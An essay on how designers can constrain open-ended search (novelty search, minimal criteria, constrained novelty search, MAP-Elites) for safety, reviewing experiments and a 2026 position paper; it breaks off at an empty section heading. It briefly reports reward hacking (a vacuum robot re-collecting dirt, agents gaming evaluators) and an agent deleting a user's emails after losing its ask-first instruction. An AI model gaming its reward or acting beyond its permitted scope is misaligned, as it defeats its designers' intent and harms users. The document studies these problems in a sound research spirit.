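# Specifying goals for open-ended search without destroying its creativity

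## The problem: a search that works because it has no target

Open-ended search is computer search meant to keep producing new kinds of outcomes, with no final target. The outcomes may be images, robot controllers, programs or designs for other learning systems. Machine learning usually uses directed search instead, in which the designer writes a formal objective describing the desired outcome and an algorithm adjusts a candidate solution to score as well on it as possible. Open-ended search comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers build simulated worlds to study how evolution works. In Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation of the early 1990s, self-copying programs shared a computer's memory, and the only measure of success was surviving and replicating. Parasitic programs evolved, and then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

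Machine-learning researchers took an interest in the approach when they began to automate parts of their own work, such as the design of neural networks. Such research is hard to direct because nobody can tell early on which idea will turn out well. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of deep neural networks, whose potential was unclear for many years. They also asked whether designers can keep a search's inventions safe when they did not specify those inventions. Designers could specify more, but some of the best-known experiments in the field suggest that specifying the result can make a search fail.

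Some researchers call a system open-ended even if it has a target. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its successive products both novel and learnable. Novel means that, whatever the observer has learned by a given date, some later product will be even harder to predict. Learnable means that seeing more of the past products makes a future one easier to predict. AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind trained to win at Go, qualifies because its play kept surprising experts, who could still learn from it. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term in the older sense, for a search without a target. Safety is a harder problem for such a search than for AlphaGo, whose designers knew what they wanted and could write it down.

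### Novelty search and deception

The plainest case of a search without a target is novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, start from an ordinary evolutionary algorithm: it holds a population of candidates, scores them, lets the best reproduce with small random changes, and repeats. They then replace the score for progress with a score for novelty. The designer first chooses some measurements of what a candidate does, such as where a robot ends up. These measurements make up the behaviour space, and distance in that space expresses how differently two candidates behave. The novelty of a candidate x is its sparseness, the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

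ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest and so on, and experimenters choose k by trial and error. The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared, meaning that their sparseness exceeded a set threshold. Candidates score higher in emptier parts of the space, and the archive makes it hard to score well by returning to areas already explored.

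Novelty search gives up the objective because objectives can be deceptive. An objective function rewards whatever looks closer to the goal, but the intermediate results that lead there, called stepping stones, often look no closer or even further away. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart achieves nothing and the first step to getting free is to push them together. They also give the example of a simulated two-legged robot that can't yet walk. An objective that rewards distance favours the robot that falls the furthest, which probably leads nowhere. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling, and once the archive holds the easy falls, a controller can score well only by staying upright for a while.

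They tested the idea by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The networks came from NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over generations. Objective-based search scored a robot by how close it finished to the goal, novelty search scored it by how far its finishing point lay from those of other robots, and a third version assigned scores at random. Each version had 40 runs per maze. On the easier maze, novelty search and objective-based search succeeded in every run, but novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average and objective-based search took 56,334. The harder maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the true route passes through places much farther from it. On that maze, objective-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random scoring in 4 and novelty search in 39.

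The result is due partly to the designers' choices and partly to the missing target. Finishing position is a very good measure of behaviour when the task is to reach a position. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different corners could count as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 runs of 40. The outer walls mattered even more. When they removed two of these walls, a robot could be novel just by wandering outside in a slightly new direction, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 runs of 100, compared with 2 of 100 for objective-based search.

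*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) describes a similar weakness: in a large behaviour space, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that will never lead to anything promising. But size alone does not seem to be the problem. In the walled maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, giving a 400-dimensional space, and performance did not drop significantly. The search did worse when it had an endless supply of novelty that was easy to reach but useless. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to constrain such a search, since at least one constraint, the walls, helped it work.

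### Images that a search could not find again

A second line of evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six Picbreeder images and made each the objective of an automated search. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, and its image encoding, in which a small network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness. They replaced human choice with a score for how closely a candidate matched the target, pixel by pixel. The automated search had a population of 150, compared with Picbreeder's 15, and could run for 30,000 generations. They ran it 20 times for each target.

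| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Mean generations, when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean connections in the new network | Connections in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

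The algorithm and the encoding could produce a skull, because they already had. Woolley and Stanley blamed the failure on the objective. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search that scores images by their resemblance to a skull rejects them, and a more accurate score would make it reject them more reliably. Woolley and Stanley also checked that their score was reasonable. When they supplied the correct wiring for the Simple image and left only five connection weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

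The comparison is uneven, however, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. Picbreeder's users could arrive at something interesting in countless ways, while the automated search had to hit one particular point. The experiment does not show that people could have bred a skull if they had set out to, and Woolley and Stanley themselves call evolving it again from scratch virtually impossible, even for a human. So the evidence favours undirected search as a way to find interesting things in general, but gives little reason to expect that it will find the particular thing a designer needs.

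Later work has also narrowed the claim that a target defeats the search. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, matched user-evolved images far better with quality-diversity algorithms, which collect the best solution found in each of many niches. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) notes that such studies, including the maze experiments, mostly compare against single-objective search and seldom against methods that pursue several objectives at once. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, summarize the image evidence as showing that single-objective evolution fails, added diversity helps, and gradient descent works well on a network whose wiring is fixed beforehand.

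In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the skull image with gradient descent, the standard training method of deep learning. Training failed on the skull network's original wiring, but when they rearranged the network into regular layers and gave it random weights, it learned the image almost perfectly. In the Picbreeder network, the symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and changing one weight can open or close the mouth. In the trained copy, however, the symmetry is absent until the last layer, and changing a weight just distorts the picture.

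In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether this matters for further learning. They repeatedly trained both kinds of network on a variation of part of an image and then on the original, and measured how much the rest of the image decayed. The Picbreeder networks forgot substantially less, provided the variation suited the way the network was organised. These are very small networks that each draw one picture, so the findings may not carry over to larger systems. Still, they suggest that a search can reach a fixed target, but the result may still be a poor stepping stone to anything else. Even that drawback may be avoidable, since an added training loss that copied the better internal organisation into fresh networks also reduced their forgetting.

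### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether and how anyone can constrain an open-ended search "such that its products are safe". Later works tend to shorten the question. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, cites their paper for tensions between continued innovation and control. Ecoffet and colleagues do describe such a tension and call it fundamental, but they leave open whether it can be resolved. Their question is about the safety of the products, and a search might be quite unpredictable yet produce nothing harmful.

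They see reasons for both answers. Open-ended systems are complex systems, in which small changes to the starting conditions can have unforeseen effects. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads wrecked local ecologies and had no effect on the pest. On the other hand, breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond well to shaping after the fact.

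Separating three levels of goals helps locate where a search goes wrong. The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the search, including safety. The explicit incentive is the selection pressure written into the algorithm. The agent incentive is what an agent produced by the search in effect pursues, and it exists only if that agent can learn. Gaps can open between any two levels. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever, which satisfies the explicit incentive but not the ideal objective. Hunger in humans shows a gap between the explicit incentive and the agent incentive. It once served survival and reproduction, but where food is plentiful it can lead to obesity.

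All this applies to directed search too, but there the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. A designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which pressures will produce creative results. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction, because those pressures produced intelligence once, on Earth. The incentive doesn't specify intelligence, let alone safe intelligence, and a designer who dislikes the results cannot correct them just by describing better ones. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the designer to an economic regulator or a research funding body rather than to a product designer. A regulator sets the rules and conditions under which other people invent things, and so influences the inventions only indirectly.

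A proposed experiment would measure how much influence remains when the search is steered only indirectly. It assumes that the ideal objective is known exactly, as a function that scores agents. A controller, itself a trained model, receives this function and returns an explicit incentive. The open-ended search produces agents under that incentive, and the function scores them. Training then adjusts the controller so that its next incentives lead to better-scoring agents. The controller might, for example, direct breeding in an artificial-life world.

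If this worked, it would show that someone who knew precisely what they wanted could choose incentives that bring it about. It would not help anyone write the function for "useful and harmless", and Ecoffet and colleagues say the experiment leaves this specification problem unsolved. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a badly trained controller and an unsteerable search would look much the same. Deception might also affect the controller's training, since that is itself a directed search and the right incentives may score poorly at first. A simpler test they suggest is to run a search for a while, then split it into copies with different random seeds and measure how far the copies diverge. They also suggest a benchmark for selective discovery, which means finding desirable outcomes without ever evaluating or producing the forbidden ones.

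### What human evolution can show

Ecoffet and colleagues are not sure that the three levels should agree as closely as possible, and they use human evolution to explain why. They treat evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans acquired desires that served this incentive, but also the ability to reason, which led them to question those desires and to use birth control. They now pursue love, justice, art and understanding, much of which a society devoted to maximizing reproduction would cut as waste. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth came from humans transcending the incentive that produced them, and a designer might even want the agents of an open-ended search to do the same.

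A single case can show that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The humans who judge this outcome good also got their values from the process that produced it. If the ideal objective had been reproduction, the same history would count as a loss of control. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that biology offers only one example of open-endedness, and that the evidence on whether evolution would go the same way twice is mixed. They suggest that convergence on human-like morals may be more likely if moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral facts a reasoning agent could discover. They also grant that a very capable optimiser could in principle pursue a worthless end. The case is a good reason not to assume that every divergence is bad, but it does not show a designer how to get a good one.

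### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, thought its problems were reasonable to work on but doubted that they were new. Shah expected the work to be much like that needed for deep reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, with "differences in difficulty, not differences in what problems qualitatively need to be solved".

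The objection seems right about the problems. The three levels build on an existing framework from DeepMind, and most of the proposed research, such as interpretability, safe exploration and transfer from simulation to the real world, was already familiar. The objection is weaker on remedies. When a trained agent exploits a flaw in its reward, a natural response is to write a reward closer to what the designer wants. The maze and Picbreeder results suggest that in an open-ended search this response can stop the search from making its discoveries. That is arguably still a matter of difficulty, since rewards in reinforcement learning can be deceptive too, but the difference is large enough to need its own methods. Shah partly acknowledges this, saying in summary that with open-ended search it is much less clear how far anyone could control the result, even if they knew which result they wanted.

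Many systems now called "open-ended" fit Shah's description rather well. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe open-ended discovery as a setting where "the objective is clear, but the optimal solution is unknown". In their framework, several language-model agents work on one problem in parallel and share their notes, past attempts and reusable tools. An evaluator scores every attempt, and the agents try to raise the score. When the task was to minimize the processor cycles a program needs, four agents lowered the best known result from 1,363 cycles to 1,103. To avoid dead ends, CORAL prompts an agent to try a fundamentally different approach after five evaluations without improvement, but the objective stays the same. In the 2020 paper's terms, this is directed search with an inventive method of proposing candidates.

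This approach carries a familiar risk that the agents may learn to game the evaluator. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hide the grading code from the agents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which documents unexpected behaviour in AI systems, reports that learning algorithms often circumvent constraints or game the system in this way. Qu and colleagues also concede that their method assumes a reasonably well-specified evaluator, which many important problems lack, and suggest that the evaluator may have to evolve along with the solutions. An evolving evaluator would make such systems more open-ended in the older sense and raise the older question again. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a conceptual paper on what AI systems would need for stronger forms of open-endedness, warns that a system able to extend its own evaluation would be hard to constrain because it was open-ended, and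 treats the design of suitable constraints as an open problem.

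## Rules that reject outcomes: minimal criteria and constrained novelty search

The simplest way to constrain an open-ended search is to reject some of its outcomes. The designer specifies only what a candidate must do, or must not do, to stay in the search, and leaves open what the search should find. In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) called such a rule a minimal criterion, meaning a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before it may reproduce. They were thinking of biology, where organisms only have to survive and reproduce, and evolution has found many ways to do that. Evolutionary algorithms, by contrast, usually model evolution as a contest for the highest score.

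Minimal criteria novelty search differs from novelty search only in giving a score of zero to any candidate that fails the criterion, which leaves it almost no chance of having offspring. Candidates that pass keep their novelty scores. Passing by a wide margin earns nothing extra, so the criterion does not turn into an objective.

The method addresses the weakness that novelty search showed in the maze without outer walls, because a criterion such as staying within the maze replaces the missing walls. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) reports that in two maze tasks the 2010 method found solutions more consistently than pure novelty search or objective-based search. Here a constraint improved the search, but it excluded only places that the designers already knew were useless. A safety rule may have to exclude useful places.

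### A worked example

Suppose behaviour is a single number, the archive holds past candidates at 0, 1 and 2, and novelty is the mean distance to the k = 2 nearest neighbours. Three new candidates appear at 2.5, 6 and 9. To keep the sums short, we count only neighbours in the archive, so the two nearest to each new candidate are the points at 1 and 2.

| Candidate | Distances to 2 and 1 | Novelty | If values above 8 are forbidden | If values above 3 are forbidden |
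|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.0 | passes | passes, ranks first |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 | passes, ranks first | fails |
| 9 | 7 and 8 | 7.5 | fails | fails |

Without a rule, the search favours the candidate at 9. The looser rule does little harm, because the candidate at 6 is still far from anything in the archive. The stricter rule leaves only the candidate at 2.5. The search selects it despite its low novelty, and its offspring will mostly land close to places the search has already visited.

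The scores don't reflect two further drawbacks. Because the rule applies to measured behaviour, the algorithm had to evaluate the candidate at 9 before rejecting it. That is harmless in a simulation, but a robot on a factory floor or a program on a live network could do damage during the test. Selective discovery, which avoids even the evaluation, needs more than a rule of this kind. Rejecting the candidate at 9 also prevents the search from using it as a stepping stone to permitted outcomes. One of its offspring might have landed at 7, which the looser rule allows and which is more novel than 6.

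### Starting from nothing that passes

If no candidate in the population meets the minimal criterion, every score is zero and selection is random. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggested starting with a population that includes a candidate that already passes, but Gomes and colleagues point out that someone may have to evolve this candidate specially. They also note that choosing the criterion takes knowledge of the domain, and that a badly chosen one can exclude whole types of solution. A strict criterion also wastes evaluations, because even a small mutation of a passing candidate often fails.

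In *Progressive Minimal Criteria Novelty Search* (2012), the same researchers proposed a threshold that rises during the search. It applies to a fitness score, and it starts at the lowest possible value so that every candidate passes. After each generation the algorithm updates it:

new threshold = old threshold + S · max(0, v − old threshold)

Here v is the score of a chosen percentile of the population, and S controls how fast the threshold rises toward v. In their 2013 experiments, Gomes and colleagues used the median and set S to 0.25. If the threshold is 0.2 and the median score is 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.3. If the median then falls to 0.25, the threshold stays at 0.3 because it can never go down.

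They tested this on a swarm of simulated robots that had to share one charging station. One behaviour space used two measurements, the number of robots that survived and their average energy. A larger one added the robots' movement and their distance from the station. Pure novelty search did badly in the larger space because robots can move in new ways much more easily than they can survive. In almost all the regions it explored, at most one robot was alive at the end. Over 30 runs per method, the rising threshold led to significantly better solutions than pure novelty search in the larger space and similar ones in the smaller. It found the same broad range of behaviours but spent less effort on the failures.

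So at least one filter improved results without a visible loss of variety. Its pass-or-fail form may not be the reason, however, because a weighted sum of novelty and fitness also beat pure novelty search in the larger space. The rising threshold also has defects as a model for a safety rule. It lets everything through at first, its later level depends on how well the rest of the population scores, and it needs a fitness function, which is the kind of objective that open-ended search was meant to avoid.

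### Keeping the failures

Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, objected that a minimal criterion throws away information. A candidate that fails may be one small change from passing, or may lie on the way to a separate group of acceptable candidates. They proposed keeping two populations, a feasible one for candidates that satisfy the constraints and an infeasible one for those that do not. Parents mate only within their own population, but offspring that belong in the other population move to it.

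The feasible population always evolves towards novelty. In feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS), the infeasible population evolves towards satisfying the constraints. In feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS), it also evolves towards novelty, with its own archive, to try to reach feasible regions far from the known ones. Both versions work better if the feasible population produces at least half of all offspring, even when it is small.

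The test problem was generating maps for strategy games. A map is a grid of open tiles, obstacles, player bases and resources, and it is playable if open paths connect every base to all other bases and resources. The difference between two maps is the share of tiles that differ. In *Constrained Novelty Search* (2015), Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius ran each method 50 times for 100 generations, with a total population of 100. About 3% of random small maps were playable, but only ten in a million large ones were. The table gives the results when offspring came mainly from combining two parents.

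| Map size | Method | Runs that found a playable map | Playable maps at the end | Mean difference between playable maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Novelty search | 50 | 14.7 | 0.523 |
| Small | Minimal criteria | 50 | 96.7 | 0.402 |
| Small | FINS | 50 | 51.6 | 0.467 |
| Small | FI2NS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.523 |
| Large | Novelty search | 34 | 0.1 | 0.000 |
| Large | Minimal criteria | 7 | 85.9 | 0.176 |
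| Large | FINS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.361 |
| Large | FI2NS | 30 | 44.1 | 0.293 |

On large maps, minimal criteria search usually failed to find a playable map because it was searching at random. When it did find one, it soon filled the population with playable maps, but they were much alike. Its average of 85.9 can only refer to the seven successful runs. If the other 43 count as zero, the average is about 12, compared with 48.9 for FINS. Unconstrained novelty search often found playable maps and then lost them, because its scoring did not favour them over unplayable ones.

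The advantage of two populations depends on the conditions. Minimal criteria search ended with significantly more playable maps in 41 of 42 comparisons. FINS and FI2NS each had significantly more varied maps than minimal criteria search in 28, though not exactly the same 28. The exceptions came mostly from populations of 20 or 50, which are too small to divide. When offspring came from mutation alone, every method found playable large maps in all 50 runs, and the difference in variety nearly disappeared (0.544 for FINS and 0.540 for minimal criteria search). When parents were combined again, including a single playable map in the starting population raised the variety of large maps from 0.176 to 0.274 for minimal criteria search and from 0.293 to 0.431 for FI2NS.

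The measure of variety is also crude. Liapis and colleagues note that a map and its mirror image play identically but can differ in most of their tiles.

Keeping the failures is often worthwhile for game maps, and an unplayable map hurts nobody. For safety it has a serious drawback, because the method deliberately stores, evaluates and breeds forbidden candidates. FI2NS even rewards them for failing in new ways. A search for new chemicals or software would build up a varied collection of the things its designers wanted to exclude. FINS at least pushes the infeasible population towards the permitted region, but it needs a measure of how far a candidate is from being acceptable. Most kinds of harm have no measure as simple as counting the blocked paths in a map.

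### How strict the criterion should be

A designer who chooses a plain pass-or-fail rule must still decide how strict to make it. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested the effect of strictness in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature's body is a small image, and a neural network steers it using colour sensors and a compass. To reproduce, the creature must move away from its birthplace and plant itself where the colours on the ground match those of its body. It stays there permanently, and its colours become part of the ground that later creatures must match. Every creature that plants successfully gets a turn to reproduce, so there is no explicit competition. The experimenters can change how close the match must be without changing anything else.

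Soros and colleagues made 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each, and each run took five to seven days. Twenty runs required a match of 87.5%, ten required 95% and ten required 75%. In the remaining ten, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. To measure variety, they divided the space of possible body colours into 216 bins and counted how many the population filled over a whole run. Every 250 reproductions, they also counted the separate clusters of filled bins. A cluster count near one means either that the creatures are all alike or that they fill the whole space.

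| Required match | Runs | Colour bins filled (of 216) | Mean number of clusters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 | The widest range of behaviours |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 | Early chaos, then no change at all |

Evolution stagnated both under the strict criterion and without any criterion. Under the strict criterion, the creatures kept close to the magenta and blue of their first ancestor. They became better at planting, and the success rate roughly doubled over time in the runs with a criterion, but they kept doing much the same thing. Without a criterion, the population lost the ability to plant. Creatures followed simple paths or crashed into walls, and by the end none of them tried to plant, although any attempt would have succeeded.

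The worlds without a criterion would have ranked first on the colour measurements alone, because they filled every bin and formed the most clusters. Only the creatures' behaviour and the planting rate showed the collapse. Anyone who tunes a constraint by a measure of variety could miss a collapse in the same way.

The experiment supports a middle setting but does not locate it precisely. Soros and colleagues tried three thresholds and tested nothing between 75% and no criterion. The control removed the colour match, but it also removed the requirements that creatures move away before planting and that they plant at all. Its failure therefore shows what happens when creatures need no competence, and a very loose colour rule might still have worked well. The strict worlds might also have diversified eventually, since Soros and colleagues suggest that longer runs could partly compensate for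 strictness.

A world of coloured creatures cannot show much about safety. Its criterion is a task to perform, while a safety rule is usually a prohibition, and a creature can obey most prohibitions by doing nothing. The simulator also measures the colour match exactly, and a creature that fails to match can do no harm. Most importantly, Soros and colleagues could favour whichever threshold produced the liveliest world. With a dangerous technology, the acceptable level of risk determines the threshold, which may well fall in the range where the search stagnates.

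### Staying close to known safe behaviour

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) applies constraints to current systems, chiefly agents that run on language models. The paper presents its proposals as research directions and does not test them. One proposal is to confine exploration to a small distance from behaviour already known to be safe. In the worked example, if 0, 1 and 2 are safe and the permitted distance is 1, the search may go no higher than 3. This is the same strict rule that left only the candidate at 2.5.

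The rule becomes less restrictive if the safe region can grow. Once testers approve 2.5, the limit moves to 3.5, and a series of approved steps could reach 6. But if everything between 4 and 5.5 is dangerous, no permitted step crosses the gap, and the search never finds the safe outcomes beyond it. FI2NS, which was meant to find such isolated regions, does so by exploring the forbidden region between them. Even within the limit, the rule relies on small changes in behaviour bringing only small changes in risk.

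A second proposal is a budget for complexity or novelty, which caps how much each product may differ from the one before. This slows the search so that people can keep up, but it does not permanently rule out any region. Many small steps can still add up to a dangerous result, so the budget's usefulness depends on how well people check the products in the extra time.

Sheth and colleagues also propose written principles that a system must never violate, but they concede that these cannot cover every kind of unsafe behaviour. An agent can also lose a written principle, as one of their examples shows. An agent built with the software OpenClaw had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. A candidate cannot lose a minimal criterion in this way, because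 the algorithm applies it from outside. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into such algorithms too, and name minimal criterion coevolution as a possible framework. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), Brant and Stanley evolved mazes and maze-solving agents together, each population under its own criterion, and obtained a broad range of both in a single run without a novelty archive.

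These proposals rest on a claimed trade-off. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot maximise speed (the rate at which it produces new things), novelty and safety together. They also make the stronger claim that improving any two necessarily worsens the third. The weaker claim is plausible. If people must check every product, faster production leaves less time for each, and more original products take longer to understand. They do not prove the stronger claim, which would rule out even a better checking tool that let a system run faster and more safely at the same level of novelty.

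Their main illustration is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This is good evidence that security can lag behind rapid growth, but such lags also occur with ordinary software, and the example does not show that this one was unavoidable.

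Their formal definitions do not supply the missing proof. They write R_t(A) for the harm that an observer, knowing what is known at time t, expects from a product A. A product is acceptably safe if this value is no greater than a limit ε. Safety certification fails if one product is within the limit and a later one, A*, is not:

R_t(A) ≤ ε, but R_t(A*) > ε

The definition is useful because it shows that approval of today's products does not extend to tomorrow's, but it does not imply that a later product must exceed the limit. A system that invented new, harmless puzzles forever would satisfy the definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues adopt from Hughes and colleagues, and its expected harm could stay at zero. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge something similar about their matching condition for human values, which they describe as "not derivable from novelty and learnability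 alone". The formula also uses estimates of both risks made at the same time t, so it does not cover the more worrying case, in which a product looks safe when people approve it and later turns out not to be.

Sheth and colleagues consider the opposing view that open-ended systems are so hard to constrain that safety measures will either fail or destroy what makes the systems valuable. They reply that they want people to study the risks before deployment, not to limit development broadly. This could preserve the benefits and prevent both harmful failures and hasty overregulation afterwards. They would also allow freer exploration in art and games than in science or robotics. Their reply answers the worry about excessive restriction fairly well, since studying the risks restricts very little. It does not answer the charge that safety measures are futile, because early study might equally show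 that no available constraint is both effective and loose enough to leave the search creative.

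## Maps of wanted and unwanted outcomes: quality-diversity and selective discovery

With a minimal criterion, a designer can only keep or reject an outcome. Quality-diversity algorithms let the designer describe outcomes more fully. The designer maps the possible kinds of outcome and divides the map into niches, and the algorithm keeps the best solution it finds in each. The designer can also mark unwanted niches as forbidden.

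### How MAP-Elites fills a map

The best-known algorithm of this family is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with the example of designing robots:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight.
2. The user divides each feature into intervals. Ten intervals for height and ten for weight give a map of 100 niches.
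3. The algorithm generates some random designs, tests them, and places each in the niche that matches its measured height and weight.
4. It picks an occupied niche at random, makes a slightly changed copy of the design there, and tests the copy.
5. The copy goes into the niche that matches its own features, if that niche is empty or the copy is faster than the occupant. The algorithm discards the slower of the two and returns to step 4.

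A design competes only with others in its niche. The best tall, heavy robot keeps its place with a speed of 3 even if a short, light one reaches 9, because only a faster tall, heavy robot can replace it. Some niches may stay empty, either because no such robot can exist or because the search never finds one.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) reports that, in a test with a simulated six-legged robot, MAP-Elites filled 68% of the map after a million evaluations, compared with 38% for random sampling. Mouret and Clune also used MAP-Elites to evolve networks that recognise patterns on a small artificial retina, and compared it with random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and a version of novelty search with local competition. MAP-Elites covered more of the map and found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for the best network. Mouret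 and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments.

They also traced where the solutions came from. Most had a parent in the same region of the map, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen solutions passed through many regions. A solution in one niche can therefore be a stepping stone to a solution in a distant one. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a walking robot. A search for ways to walk forward would discard a gait that turns right, while a search for ways to walk in all directions keeps it and may later adapt it into a forward gait. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each niche than separate searches did.

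### What the designer decides

The designer chooses the features, the size of the niches and the measure of quality within each niche. The search determines which solutions fill the map and how it reaches them. This division can help when a direct reward would be hard to set. In earlier work on soft robots, Clune and colleagues wanted designs that used a stiff, bone-like material, but the robots that evolved rarely contained it. Rewarding bone might have produced robots with far too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount. The designer doesn't have to choose an amount if it is an axis of the map, because the algorithm looks for the best robot at every level.

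MAP-Elites is limited to the fixed, finite set of niches in its map. Novelty search can continue for as long as the behaviour space has empty regions, but once MAP-Elites has filled all the niches it can reach, it can only improve their occupants. It is therefore less open-ended than an ideal search would be, even if its route through the map is unpredictable.

The map also leaves out whatever the designer did not think to measure. Mouret and Clune suggest a map of drug molecules by size, cost and perishability, with effectiveness as the measure of quality. Unless the designer thought to add toxicity as an axis, such a map could fill up with toxic molecules without showing which ones they were.

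In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) used constraint violations as the axes of the map. Each axis measures violation of one constraint in five intervals, from none to large. The map shows how much performance improves if the user tolerates a small violation. On 18 standard problems, the basic algorithm did not always match specialised methods, especially where a constraint required two quantities to be exactly equal. The approach may suit an engineer who has some freedom to set tolerances, but it is less suitable when violations are dangerous, because the algorithm tries to find the best solution at every level of violation.

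### Feasible and infeasible solutions in each niche

Constrained MAP-Elites combines the map with the two-population method that Liapis and colleagues used for strategy maps. Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Talakat* to generate levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges very large numbers of projectiles. Plain MAP-Elites had done poorly because a level could contain bullet sources that created further sources, and these could multiply into the millions within a fraction of a second and slow the whole search.

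Khalifa and colleagues therefore limited the number of sources and required at least ten bullets on screen for more than half of the level. Each niche holds up to 50 levels, divided into a feasible and an infeasible population. Feasible levels compete on how long an automated player survives. Infeasible levels compete on survival multiplied by the share of time that bullets are present. A changed copy can move to another niche, to the other population, or both. When a niche exceeds its limit, the algorithm removes infeasible levels first.

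The map had three axes with 11 values each: how often the player had to change its movements, how many bullets came close, and how much of the screen they covered. Khalifa and colleagues ran the search for 24 hours with each of nine automated players, which differed in reaction speed and planning time. With the quickest reactions, the search found survivable levels that scored 8 out of 10 for changes of movement, higher than any survivable level found with a slower player. The designers could influence difficulty by choosing the player, without writing a formula for a good level.

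The experiment gives less information about the constraint itself. Khalifa and colleagues report no figures for plain MAP-Elites, so the contribution of the infeasible population is unknown. One of the nine runs found far fewer good levels than the others for no clear reason. The third axis was also a poor measure of difficulty, since survivable levels were about as likely to have many bullets on screen as few.

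A designer can also steer the search while it runs. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) generated apartment floor plans, keeping feasible and infeasible plans in separate maps. The user picks a favourite from four feasible plans, and the algorithm then breeds only from a small window of the map around that choice. In tests with simulated users, the method explored less of the map than MAP-Elites but found plans closer to the users' taste.

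### Who supplies the axes and the scores

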